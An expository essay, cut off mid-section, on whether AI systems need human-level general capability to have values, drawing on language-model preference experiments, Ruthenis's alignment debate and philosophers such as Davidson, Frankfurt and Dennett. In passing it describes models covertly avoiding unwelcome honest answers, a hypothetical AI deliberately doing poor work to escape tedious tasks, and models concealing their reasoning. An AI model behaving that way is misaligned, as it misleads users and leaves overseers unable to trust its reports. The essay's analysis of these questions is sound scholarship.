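# Does an AI system need human-level general capability before it can have values?

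## What does it mean to say that an AI system has values?

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about when an AI system begins to have values of its own, meaning lasting preferences that guide its choices across many situations. On the threshold view, a system has values only once it reaches human-level general capability, which means roughly matching human competence across most cognitive tasks. On the graded view, having values is a matter of degree and can begin well below that level. "Values" in this debate includes more than moral values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses the word for "systematic preferences" of any kind, including both a shopper's concern for reliability and a judge's concern for fairness.

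In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 language models (the systems behind chatbots) two versions of the same task, one exactly twice as long as the other. Each model had to pick a version and then do it. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. When tedious and creative tasks required the same length of output, the models usually chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones, so a dislike of long answers cannot fully explain their choices.

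Suppose a chatbot does this every time. It has a preference, but most people would want to know more before calling that preference a value. They would want to know whether the choice stays the same when the question is reworded or the options are reordered. (Several of the models strongly favoured one position on the page, and the researchers had to correct for it.) They would also want to know whether the pattern extends from word-sorting to dull work in general, and whether the chatbot would give something up to avoid dull work or avoid it without being offered two options. Some authors would also ask whether the system endorses the preference on reflection.

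### Preference, desire, goal, value and reward

A preference is a disposition to choose or rank one outcome above another. Some people want a definition that requires more than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, which suggests something mental behind the choice. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, though economists have largely not followed him. Wang and colleagues use the first definition, so they can study what models choose without first settling what, if anything, goes on inside them.

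A desire is a state that moves a system to act to bring about an outcome. A desire concerns a single outcome, while a preference compares two. Someone who would rather break an arm than a leg has a preference but wants neither injury. Philosophers dispute whether desire or preference is more basic. *Preference as Desire* argues that a preference is just a comparison of how much each alternative is desired. But if a preference requires only a ranking, a chatbot can have one by ranking two tasks whenever a user asks, while showing no sign of wanting either.

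The researchers came closer to testing for desire when they told the models that they had "free time". When the models could only write text, they produced 400 essays, and another model labelled 84 percent of them "contemplative". When they had web search and a command line, GPT 5.4 read astronomy news, while Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns. This is some evidence that the models are inclined towards particular activities, but it is limited because a prompt opened every session and the tool sessions stopped after ten turns at most.

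A goal is an outcome that a system is currently directing its actions towards. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses software characters in a simulated town called Smallville, each one a language model wrapped in a program that stores memories and plans. One character's written description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and worked the answers into the plan. The goal guided much of its behaviour, but one would want to see the character seek company in other situations, after the party was over, before saying that it valued company.

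A value is a lasting and fairly general preference. The *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) draws a similar distinction between deep values, such as achievement, and "shallow preferences". A chatbot's preference for bullet points would be shallow. A tendency towards honesty would be a much better candidate for a value if it showed up in both tax advice and condolence letters, and held even when a flattering answer would have pleased the user more.

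Training reward differs from all of these. It is a number that a training procedure assigns to a model's output; the procedure then adjusts the model's internal parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward shapes the system during training, but the finished system need not aim at it. Suppose developers reward a chess program for winning, but train it only against opponents who lose as soon as their queen is gone. The program might learn to hunt queens. If it kept doing so against a stronger opponent and lost, it would be pursuing a goal that nobody had rewarded for its own sake.

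Tedium aversion may be a real example of the same gap. Wang and colleagues point out that models avoid tedious tasks even though developers often reward them for doing such tasks. The researchers could not trace the source of the aversion because they had no access to the models from before the later stages of training. Even where reward does shape a model, it does so imprecisely. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) observes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers, treats every judgement alike, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a passing taste.

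### Two scales: generality and agency

The threshold view depends on how human-level capability is defined, and definitions differ. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten domains from the psychology of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory, vision and speed, and weights each at 10 percent, so a score of 100 percent means human level. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, and both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. Newer models have come out since.

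In another scheme, Morris and colleagues compare systems with skilled adults and count a general system as "Competent" only if it reaches median performance on most tasks. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to the idea of "human-level intelligence", arguing that there is no agreed set of tasks or agreed way to add up abilities across them. The objection means that two people who hold the threshold view may disagree about whether a given system has crossed the threshold, but it does not show that the view is false.

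Agency is the capacity to pursue goals by choosing actions for their expected effects, and it also comes in degrees. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade AI agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is how far a system acts without outside direction, efficacy is how much it can change its surroundings, and goal complexity ranges from a single direct aim to balancing many subgoals and inventing new ones. The fourth, generality, is the range of tasks a system can handle. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, contrasts these five steps of generality with the narrow-or-general split in Morris and colleagues' scheme. For the question of values, it helps to separate generality from the other three dimensions and treat those three as a scale of agency, because which scale matters is part of the dispute.

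Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded the Go program AlphaGo, the chatbot ChatGPT-3.5, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. The chess engine below has the same levels as AlphaGo, the chatbot has the same levels as ChatGPT-3.5, and the long-running agent's levels start from those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The levels for the thermostat and the dog are rough extensions of the same definitions.

| System | Generality | Agency |
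|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | One task (level 1 at most) | Next to none: it reacts to temperature and predicts nothing |
| Chess engine | One game (level 1) | One goal, pursued through long sequences of moves (goal complexity 2) |
| Dog | Several kinds of task, but no reading or mathematics | Acts without direction, and seeks food, company and safety by varied means |
| Chatbot | Several domains (level 3) | Partial autonomy (level 2), goal complexity 3 |
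| Long-running software agent | Several domains (level 3) or more | Autonomy 3 and goal complexity 4, or more |

A system's efficacy is a poor guide to whether it has values. Under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grid, any device with a small effect on the physical world gets level 3, so a thermostat would rank equal to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and above AlphaGo. But a thermostat doesn't select actions for their expected effects.

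*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that definitions of AGI built on human intelligence tests leave out autonomous agency and do not state whether performance on request is enough. A system might therefore reach human-level capability by answering every question well, even if it never started anything on its own.

Dogs are a problem for the view that values require human-level general capability. A dog cannot do most of what Hendrycks and colleagues test, yet it has lasting likes and dislikes that shape what it does from day to day. One reply draws on a philosophical tradition, described by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in which a dog simply eats when hungry, while a human can ask why she eats under stress and resolve to stop. If values require that kind of reflection, dogs have no values. But they would lack values because they cannot reflect, and it is not obvious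 that reflection requires competence across most cognitive tasks.

### Necessary conditions, sufficient conditions and correlations

A condition is necessary for values if nothing has values without it. It is sufficient if everything that meets it has values. The debate about desire shows how differently the two kinds of claim fail. On the simplest theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. A woman who stutters is disposed to stutter and has no desire to, so the disposition is not sufficient. A person who wishes that pi were a rational number seems to have a desire with no matching disposition to act, so the disposition may not be necessary either. (Defenders of the theory reply that this is a mere wish.)

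According to the threshold view, an AI system can have values only if it has human-level general capability. A counterexample would be a system that has values but lacks that capability. A system with human-level capability but no values would refute only the converse, that every system with human-level capability has values. An argument for that converse would not support the threshold view either.

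A correlation is weaker than either condition. Wang and colleagues checked how often a model's choices ran in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Across their 20 models, circles in choices between questions became rarer as scores on a general capability index rose, with a correlation of −0.67 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relation). So capability and consistency tend to go together, but this doesn't show that consistency requires high capability, let alone human-level capability. A third factor, such as changes in how developers train their stronger models, could cause both.

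### Four claims that share the same words

"An AI system needs human-level capability before it can have values" can express at least four claims, and different evidence bears on each.

The conceptual claim is that nothing below human level could count as having values. This is a claim about what values are, so even an imaginary counterexample would refute it, provided that the example is coherent and clearly involves values. There may also be real counterexamples. A person whose brain injury stops her from forming new long-term memories would lose most or all of one of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains, but nobody would conclude that she had stopped valuing her children. A defender can lower the required level of capability so that she qualifies, or count her as a member of a species that normally meets it, but either reply needs a reason that does not also qualify dogs. Experiments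 on chatbots are less effective against the conceptual claim, because someone who holds that what a chatbot has is not the right kind of thing to be a value will not be persuaded by more data on its choices. A defender can also make the claim true by definition, but then we learn nothing about AI systems from it.

The developmental claim is that values in fact appear only at about the human level. Someone who holds it can accept that a weaker system could have values and still expect that none will. Given an agreed test for values, a single weaker system that passed would refute the claim. *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), claims to describe such a case. It reports that language models' preferences showed a high degree of coherence, which emerged as the models grew larger, and concludes that value systems "have already emerged in AIs". A defender of the developmental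 claim will answer that a consistent ranking is not yet a value. A sharp change near the human level in whatever the agreed test measures would support the claim, while a steady rise from weak models to strong ones would fit the graded view better.

The evidential claim is that, before AI systems reach the human level, nobody can detect their values, or that any values detected reveal nothing about later systems. This can be true even if weak systems have values. To refute the first part, a researcher would need to measure a weaker model's preferences and use them to predict what it does in new situations. To refute the second, she would need to show that preferences found in earlier models carry over to their successors. Wang and colleagues' results on carry-over are mixed. All 20 models had broadly similar preferences among questions, but they agreed less when choosing between occupational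 tasks, where models tended to agree more with others of similar capability. Part of what one learns from a weak model may therefore stop applying as models improve. The evidential claim also reflects an old worry that a system too weak to gain anything by disobeying will look obedient whatever it wants.

The practical claim is that the values of AI systems below human level do not matter. A weaker system whose preferences did real harm or good would refute it. One candidate is what Wang and colleagues call covert sycophancy, in which the models avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. By the standard formula for the rating scale they used, the models would choose an otherwise similar question without that feature about 86 percent of the time. A user with a hard question has reason to care about that. But chatbots seldom choose between two users' questions, so the experiment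 does not show how much the aversion affects ordinary use.

The four claims are partly independent. The conceptual claim implies the developmental one, because values cannot appear where they cannot exist, but the developmental claim does not imply the conceptual one. The evidential and practical claims can be true or false regardless of the conceptual one. Someone who thinks it absurd to speak of a chatbot's values may still have good reason to study its preferences, if those affect users or help predict the preferences of later systems.

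Whether a system has values is also a separate question from whether it is conscious (whether there is anything it is like to be that system) and whether it has moral status (whether people owe it consideration for its own sake). Some theories connect these questions by holding that to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in it, which implies that a system without feelings has no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject that link and argue that an AI system could have desires, and even wellbeing, without consciousness. They also hold that wellbeing brings moral status, so their view has serious ethical implications. Wang and colleagues take no position on experience or moral status, and their results do not depend on one.

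## Why do some hold that only a human-level general intelligence has values?

Arguments for the threshold view usually start from humans, because humans are the only systems that everyone agrees have values. Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, made an argument of this sort about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. Other researchers had studied language models, found no hidden scheming in them, and concluded that older warnings about dangerous AI were too pessimistic. Ruthenis replied that those warnings were about a different kind of system, one that models the world and chooses actions for their consequences, as humans do, but thinks faster and wants different things. He argued that because people call both kinds of system "AI", they apply findings about one to the other without noticing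 that they need to justify doing so.

His subject was danger, and he did not claim that weaker systems have no values. But one extra premise turns his argument into a case for the threshold view:

1. Humans pursue goals by modelling the world and planning, and they revise their values by reflecting on them.
2. This kind of planning and reflection comes with general intelligence, and a system without one lacks the other.
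3. Language models react to contexts in ways they have learned, and do not plan or reflect like this.
4. So language models are not general intelligences, and their behaviour reveals little about how a general intelligence would behave.
5. Only the aims of a system that plans and reflects count as values. (This is the extra premise.)
6. So, if planning and reflection come only with general intelligence, nothing less than a general intelligence has values.

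### Reactions and plans

Some of the researchers Ruthenis was answering accept shard theory, the theory that training leaves a neural network with many separate drives, or "shards", each active in particular contexts. The tedium aversion that Wang and colleagues found can illustrate how such a drive differs from a plan. A chatbot might pick the shorter of two sorting tasks simply because prompts like the one it was given came to trigger that choice during training, without needing any idea of what happens afterwards.

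A planner that disliked tedium would look further ahead than the chatbot. It might notice that sorting the words well would bring more sorting tomorrow, and do a poor job so that the user stopped asking. It might also weigh avoiding dull work against letting the user down, and change its mind. The planner and the chatbot would make the same choice in the experiment, but the planner's dislike would also affect its behavior in situations with nothing to trigger the chatbot.

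Ruthenis accepts that humans have context-triggered drives too, but he denies that a general intelligence consists only of such drives. A human can also search through possible actions for the one that best serves a goal, keep the plan private, and reason her way to moral conclusions far from her instincts.

Ruthenis and the more optimistic researchers he was answering agreed that language models showed no such hidden planning, but they drew opposite conclusions. The optimists reasoned that strong AI need not scheme, since the strongest AI systems did not. Ruthenis reasoned that general intelligences can scheme and language models cannot, so language models are not general intelligences. He argues that the same limit keeps these models safe and prevents them from founding new fields of science, so developers who removed it to gain ability would also remove the safety. He still rates the models'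 originality low, and in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* he describes their mathematical results so far as laborious constructions out of known pieces.

His conclusion depends on premise 2, and humans are his only evidence for it. One of the originators of shard theory objected in the comments that an analogy is reliable only when the same mechanism operates in both cases. An analogue computer can simulate a spring because similar equations govern both. Nobody has shown that future AI systems will share the mechanism that produces planning in humans. Humans also mostly care about other humans and have not destroyed the world, so someone who generalised from those traits instead would reach a much more optimistic conclusion.

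Ruthenis granted that nobody has definitive evidence either way, since nobody has reverse-engineered a general intelligence and found out which of its properties can't be separated. But he argued that with human extinction at stake, developers should have to prove that a system will lack the dangerous traits. This argument supports caution, but it doesn't make premise 2 more likely to be true.

### What current models can reveal

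Ruthenis's argument best supports the evidential claim that the preferences of current models reveal little about the values of later, more general ones. He compares studying language models to studying gorilla brains to win a moral philosophy debate against a human. The comparison would work even if gorillas wanted many things, so his argument could be right even if chatbots had values of their own.

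The argument therefore supports the conceptual claim only if premise 5 is added. It supports the developmental claim only if a reaction to context can never be a value, which is much of what the dispute is about. On the practical claim, Ruthenis thinks that language models will not cause human extinction on their own initiative, but that view is compatible with smaller harms, such as the covert sycophancy that Wang and colleagues described.

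Even the evidential claim may be too strong. In the comments on Ruthenis's post, a critic who was apparently the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that the good behaviour of ordinary chatbots is weak evidence about much more powerful systems. But he thought researchers could still learn a lot from current models, especially through careful experiments with "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a certain fault. Ruthenis conceded that his title might not have been the most accurate, and agreed that current models reveal something about how training shapes a network, including the effects of different reward schedules. He still defended the narrower claim that the computations inside today's models may lack something central to a general intelligence, so nobody should assume that a general intelligence will have the same limitations.

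That concession matters for values. If researchers find out how training turns a passing reaction into a lasting preference, they will know something about the values of later systems trained in similar ways, even if they cannot predict what those values will be. Another commenter pointed out that people who studied small image-recognition networks around 2010 went on to find techniques that language models now use. Ruthenis answered that those researchers learned general lessons about neural networks, but not which algorithms a language model would learn.

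Another critic imagined that people feared an alien invasion, and that scientists caught an animal as clever as a chimpanzee from the aliens' planet and got it to follow instructions and summarise novels. The critic thought this would solve a decent part of the problem, though not all of it, and that language models were significant evidence in the same way.

Ruthenis replied with a story about a tribe that adopts a stray puppy from a technologically advanced city nearby. The puppy grows up loyal, but the tribe learns nothing from this about what the city's rulers intend. The story fits if language models and general intelligences have little in common beyond the name "AI". It fits much less well if developers build general systems by training language models further and giving them tools. In that case, the tribe would be raising one of the city's future rulers, and its observations would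 be better evidence of the rulers' intentions, though still far from conclusive.

Later in the exchange, the critic said that language models were easy to steer for systems so capable, and showed no hidden drives. The critic treated this as evidence, with a likelihood ratio between 1.5 to 1 and 2 to 1, that AI could greatly speed up science without having dangerous goals. Someone who started at 50 percent would move to between 60 and 67 percent. That is a modest change, but the critic expected larger ones as systems came closer to general intelligence, and asked when Ruthenis would start to update if he had not already.

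### Planning in writing

A language model produces text in pieces about a word long or shorter, running one round of calculation through the network, called a forward pass, for each piece. Ruthenis's restated claim is about what happens inside these passes. Greenblatt pointed out that a model might be unable to do any serious planning within a single pass and still plan well by writing out its reasoning and reading it back. He put the chance that AI could automate research and development while having this weakness at about 15 percent. Another commenter thought the chance was much higher, and cited theoretical work showing that written steps let a network solve problems it cannot solve in one pass. The commenter could imagine people who do nearly all their conscious thinking in inner speech, and who would be excellent researchers but terrible at scheming without it.

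Ruthenis answered that a system able to automate all research but unable to reason about consequences is not a coherent idea. Greenblatt basically agreed. The system he imagined would reason well about consequences, but it would do so in writing.

This makes premise 3 harder to apply. A system that weighs outcomes and revises its aims in its notes might plan and reflect as premise 5 requires, even though no single pass does either. Looking for a software agent's values in a single pass would be as strange as looking for a person's values in a tenth of a second of her brain activity. One would have to study the model, its notes and its tools together.

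Ruthenis conceded that a language model with added scaffolding (software that lets it take notes, use tools and act repeatedly) might no longer be a "mere" language model, and that his reassurances might not apply to it. But this exception protects premise 3 only by making it cover fewer systems.

The notes may also be misleading. A commenter who had worked on the problem warned that training often gives models an incentive to conceal their reasoning, and said researchers had no general way to check whether a model's written reasoning had produced its answer. If a model wrote down a noble aim but something else drove its choices, its notes would be poor evidence of its values.

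### Is general intelligence all or nothing?

The threshold view is most natural if general intelligence arrives suddenly, as Ruthenis thinks it does. He describes it as binary, and believes that some combinations of design, scale and data allow a system to learn a general-intelligence algorithm while others do not.

Another critic of Ruthenis argued that the human brain has the same core design as other mammals' brains and differs from them mainly in scale. According to this critic, humans pulled ahead when language let each generation inherit what earlier ones had learned, and a human raised by animals would just be a smart animal. Ruthenis replied that both brain design and culture matter, and that AI systems already get the benefit of culture from their training data.

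Neither position directly implies a human-level threshold. For Ruthenis, the important moment is when the algorithm appears, but a system could have the algorithm and still be worse than humans at most tasks, as a bright child is worse than an adult. His critic attributes humans' lead to language and accumulated knowledge, and a chatbot gets much of both from its training text.

### Davidson: no desires without language

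In *Rational Animals* (1982), the philosopher Donald Davidson also argued that rationality requires language. He held that to be rational, an animal or anything else must have propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing that it is raining or wanting the rain to stop. He also held that nothing can have one of these attitudes without having many others. Believing that a cat is up a tree requires many other beliefs about cats and trees, and so does wanting the cat to come down.

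Davidson's argument that desires require language has three steps. Nobody can have desires, hopes or fears without having beliefs. Nobody can have beliefs without having the concept of belief, which includes understanding that a belief can be false. Nobody can have that concept without language. If all three are right, a creature without language has no desires and therefore no values. Davidson illustrates the second step with surprise. Someone who thinks she has a coin in her pocket, and then finds the pocket empty, changes her belief and also realises that the old one was wrong.

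Course notes on Davidson from Florida State University connect the argument to Wittgenstein's remark that a dog can expect its master to beat it, but cannot expect him to beat it tomorrow. Wittgenstein seems right about "tomorrow", but he still credits the dog with an expectation, so his remark supports Davidson's conclusion less than it first appears to.

Adina Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, argues that "concept of belief" changes meaning partway through Davidson's argument. On a demanding reading, having the concept means being able to think about one's own beliefs as beliefs. That may well require language, but it is doubtful that every believer can do it. On a lighter reading, having the concept might only mean noticing when the world is not as one took it to be. Perhaps every believer can do that, but it probably doesn't require language. Roskies concludes that no single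 reading makes all the premises true.

Young children are a problem for the demanding reading. Most children under about four fail the standard tests of understanding that another person can hold a false belief, yet they talk and plainly want things.

Even if Davidson is right, his argument requires only language and the concept of belief, neither of which amounts to competence across most cognitive tasks. His point about matched sets comes closest to supporting the threshold view, because it implies that a system would need a broad range of beliefs to have any at all. But a broad range of beliefs doesn't require an equally broad range of skills. Someone can know a great deal about cats and trees while being hopeless at mathematics or unable to form new memories.

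Whether a chatbot clears Davidson's bar is a separate question. It uses language fluently and can explain what a false belief is. In later work, Davidson argued that thoughts get definite contents only when a creature interacts with another being and both respond to the same world. A model that had learned from text alone might fail that condition. A modest robot that discussed the objects in front of it with a person might meet it, and still score badly on most tests of human intelligence. (In *Rational Animals* itself, Davidson declined to decide whether the only thing that keeps computers from being rational is how they came to exist.)

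### Frankfurt and Watson: endorsing what one wants

Other philosophers have held that having values requires reflection. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires to have a certain desire. A psychologist who treats addicts might want to feel their craving in order to understand it, without wanting to take any drugs. If she also wanted the craving to move her to act, she would have what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. He considers such volitions essential to being a person.

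Frankfurt calls a creature a wanton if it has desires but no second-order volitions, which are desires about which of its desires should move it to act. According to course notes from Pomona College, he counts all non-human animals, young children and some adults as wantons. He contrasts two addicts who both take a drug. One hates his craving and wants not to act on it, but keeps giving in. The other is a wanton because he never cares which of his desires moves him.

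Frankfurt was defining persons, and he allowed that wantons have desires. An argument from his paper to a high bar for values needs the further premise that a lasting desire is a value only if its holder wants to be moved by it. Even his definition of a person seems "a bit stipulative", according to lecture notes from MIT, since most people would still call an adult without second-order volitions a person. The same worry applies to values. A four-year-old who looks out for her little brother every day may never have wondered which of her desires should win, and it would be odd to conclude that she doesn't value him.

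Even if values require second-order volitions, general capability is not sufficient for values. Frankfurt says that wantons, who lack such volitions, can be rational, so a system could match humans at most cognitive tasks without caring which of its drives prevailed.

General capability doesn't look necessary either. A chatbot might be unable to draw or count the objects in a photograph, and be slow at mathematics, yet have an urge to flatter people and want to lose that urge. If it wrote "I would rather not flatter you", that would be weak evidence that it wanted to lose the urge, since the training text contains many such sentences. It would be stronger evidence if the chatbot could choose its own next training examples and kept choosing ones that weakened the urge, even when this meant giving up something else it wanted.

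Frankfurt's condition requires the higher-level state to be a genuine want, not just a process that monitors and overrides another. An engineer could write a short program that overrides some of a spam filter's decisions, but nobody would say that the program wants the filter to behave differently. Anyone who applies the condition to an AI system therefore still has to explain what makes any of the system's states a want, and adding a higher level doesn't explain that.

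Gary Watson's paper *Free Agency* (1975) argued that a second-order desire is just another desire, so it is unclear why it, rather than the craving, should represent what the person really wants. A person could be a wanton about second-order desires too. Frankfurt had suggested that a person can end the regress of higher-order desires by identifying decisively with one desire, but Watson found this arbitrary.

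Watson proposed that valuing differs in kind from desiring. He describes a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees nothing good in doing this, not even a slight good that other considerations outweigh. For Watson, a person's values are the ends and principles that she would describe, in a calm and honest moment, as making up a good and defensible life. They yield judgements about what is best all things considered, and these judgements can conflict with what actually moves her to act.

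Watson's account provides the best philosophical support for the threshold view. Almost anything can bear on a judgement about what is best all things considered, so it may seem that only a general mind could make one. But people with very uneven abilities make these judgements. Someone who cannot do arithmetic or recognise faces can still judge that cruelty is bad and that her friends matter more than her career. If she overlooks something important, her judgement may be poor, but it is still hers. Watson's account requires the ability to judge some things worth pursuing and some connection between those judgements and action.

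### Would these abilities arrive together?

Davidson, Frankfurt and Watson describe conditions that a system could in principle meet without human-level general capability. A defender of the threshold view can grant this and still predict that no AI system will use language with understanding, care about its own drives and judge what is worthwhile until it reaches about the human level. In humans, these abilities develop alongside general intelligence and draw on one another. A person who reconsiders her loyalty to a friend uses memory, imagination and a sense of consequences together.

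Humans are weak evidence for this developmental claim because they are a single species whose abilities evolved together. Abilities that nearly always go together in people can occur separately in language models. GPT-5, for example, wrote fluently despite scoring zero on long-term memory storage.

Memory probably matters more to values than most of the abilities on that test. If a system reflects on what it wants, changes its mind, and then loses the conclusion when the session ends, it has not revised a lasting preference. But a developer could give it a way to keep its conclusions without improving its mathematics or vision.

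## Can a system far below human level have values?

Many animals want things, and none has human-level general capability, so animals are the most direct counterexample to the conceptual claim. Behaviourist psychologists once refused to explain behaviour by mental states. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are?* recounts that scientists who dropped this rule found sophisticated animal behaviour that behaviourists would not have predicted.

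### Mink that work for a swim

Animal welfare researchers borrowed a method from economics to measure what animals want. In a consumer-demand experiment, an animal has to work for a resource, and the experimenter keeps increasing the amount of work required. If the animal will work harder for one resource than for another, it wants the first one more.

In *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink* (2001), Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough gave caged mink access to seven extra compartments. One had a pool of water, and others had items such as a second nest, a raised platform or toys. One was left empty to measure how much the mink wanted extra space alone. The researchers then put weights of up to 1.25 kilograms on the doors, and the mink worked hardest to reach the pool. Locking them out of it for a day raised their levels of the stress hormone cortisol about as much as a day without food.

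Making the doors harder to push helps test whether the mink had just learned to push doors. A habit of pushing doors wouldn't explain why the same animals worked harder for water than for an empty box. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss a similar problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. A dog whines to go out as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. They suggest changing the situation to find out, for example by having the owner look sceptical and seeing whether the dog gives up.

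A defender of the threshold view can accept all this and reply that the mink has a desire, not a value. That is fair for swimming, which is a single activity. A dog's attachment to its owner is harder to dismiss as a mere desire, because it is a lasting preference that guides choice across many situations. It affects where the dog sleeps, whom it follows, how it reacts to strangers and whether it eats when the owner is away. The defender could add that a value needs its holder's endorsement, but the conditions that Frankfurt and Watson proposed don't require human-level general capability either.

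The reply is right that a value requires some breadth of ability, because a preference can guide choices across many situations only if its holder can act in them. But a dog has enough breadth for this, even though it can't do arithmetic.

The defender might also restrict the claim to machines. Animals have bodies, feelings and an evolutionary history, and perhaps a machine without these needs general intelligence to make up for them. This would explain why dogs have values and chatbots don't, but the defender would need a reason to think that skill at many tasks can replace a body or feelings. If feelings are what matter, a machine could match humans at every task on Hendrycks and colleagues' test and still have no values.

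### The thermostat's goal

Some theories attribute desires to systems far simpler than a mink. The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that people can legitimately ascribe beliefs even to a thermostat. In his account, it can believe the room is too hot, too cold or about right, and it has the goal that the room should be about right. McCarthy considers such a description legitimate if it conveys the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine.

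McCarthy knew that people can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it. He compared including it among the things that can have beliefs to counting zero and one as numbers. People who only dealt with collections of zero or one thing would have no use for arithmetic, but a number system without zero and one would be awkward. He thought mental descriptions are easiest to apply to simple machines whose workings people know, and most useful for complicated ones whose workings they don't.

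The obvious objection is that this makes having a desire trivial. If a thermostat wants the room to be warm, a thermometer might want to show the right temperature, and a river might want to reach the sea. A defender of the threshold view could then grant that thermostats have "goals" in McCarthy's sense but say the dispute was never about goals of that kind. Refuting the conceptual claim requires a theory that excludes the thermometer but includes something well below human level.

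### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one uses its physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, one assumes it works as its maker intended, as people do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, asks what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will do what best serves those wants given those beliefs. A chess player facing a computer usually takes the intentional stance, because predicting its moves from its circuits would take far too long. She assumes it wants to win, looks for its best move, and expects it to play that move.

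Dennett, an interpretationist, held that any system whose behaviour this method predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". That alone would not exclude the thermometer, so, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain, interpretationists like Dennett add that the mental description must explain the system better than describing it as a physical object or an artefact does. A thermometer fails this test because "the liquid expands when it warms" explains everything it does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that even earthworms pass, since a simpler mechanical or neurological explanation is probably available.

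This remedy raises the question of who is doing the explaining. Dennett imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict every human movement from the particles involved. The intentional stance would add no predictive power for them, but it would be odd if their arrival meant that humans had no desires. Dennett answered that the Martians would miss a real pattern. A person can order shares by phone, by letter or in person, and the physics is completely different each time, but she is always trying to buy the same shares. If a mental description is better because it captures patterns like this, it doesn't become worse when a cleverer observer arrives.

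The test can also apply to machines with known designs. An engineer may understand every step of a chess program's search and still find "it is trying to protect its king" the best explanation of a move. The program passes the test, at least for its behaviour on the board, though it can only play chess. So under interpretationism, the program is a clear case of a system with something like a desire and almost no general capability.

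A chess program that plays to win does not necessarily value winning. Dennett saw no sharp line between a thermostat and a system with real beliefs. He imagined giving a thermostat more and more ways to sense and affect a room, until its internal states could hardly be about anything but that room. *Desire homuncularism*, a talk abstract, applies this idea to goals. It argues that people deny that AlphaGo truly cares about winning because its goal is "thin", like a traditional thermostat's, even though its model of the game is complex. On this view, a thicker goal is harder to satisfy by a trick. A company that aims only at profit can be fooled by false numbers in a spreadsheet, while a volunteer club is harder to fool because its members want different things. A chess engine might then care more about winning if its goal were tied to the world in more ways, even if it learned to do nothing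 else.

### Dispositions to act

Dispositionalists identify beliefs and desires with tendencies to behave or think in certain ways. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Robert Stalnaker's version, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. Each definition relies on the other, so an observer must infer beliefs and desires together from the whole pattern of behaviour.

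If the researchers moved the pool to another compartment while a mink slept, the mink would probably push the old door the next morning. It would fail to reach the water, but its behaviour would still fit a desire to swim and a false belief about where the pool was. The link to belief also helps distinguish the woman's unwanted stutter from a desire to stutter. If she learned that some exercise made her stutter more, she would avoid it, which someone who wanted to stutter would not do.

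Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that on views like Stalnaker's, even a simple agent trained by reward could have beliefs, if it responded to changes in its surroundings in ways that promoted its goal. Such an agent might do nothing but find its way through a maze.

Other dispositionalists, such as Eric Schwitzgebel, also include conscious experience. On his account, a typical belief involves tendencies to have certain experiences, so a system with the right behaviour and thinking but no experience is a borderline case of belief. The hedonic theory of desire is stricter. It ties wanting to pleasure, so a machine that cannot feel has no desires, however capable it is.

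Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find these additions poorly motivated. Someone might want to keep a promise purely out of duty, without expecting to enjoy it. And if intelligent aliens arrived, people could reasonably conclude that they had beliefs and desires while still unsure whether they were conscious. The alien example is weaker, because being able to recognise desires without checking for consciousness doesn't show that desires can exist without it, just as being able to recognise a cow without checking for a heart doesn't show that cows can live without one. But even if the hedonic theory is right, it requires a system to have feelings, not general capability, in order to have desires.

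### What representation requires inside a network

Representationalists hold that a desire requires an internal state that stands for an outcome and plays the right part in causing behaviour. Jerry Fodor gave three conditions for a theory to count as one about beliefs and desires. It must posit states that can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied. Those states must cause things. Ordinary generalisations about beliefs and desires, such as that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want, must also be largely true of those states.

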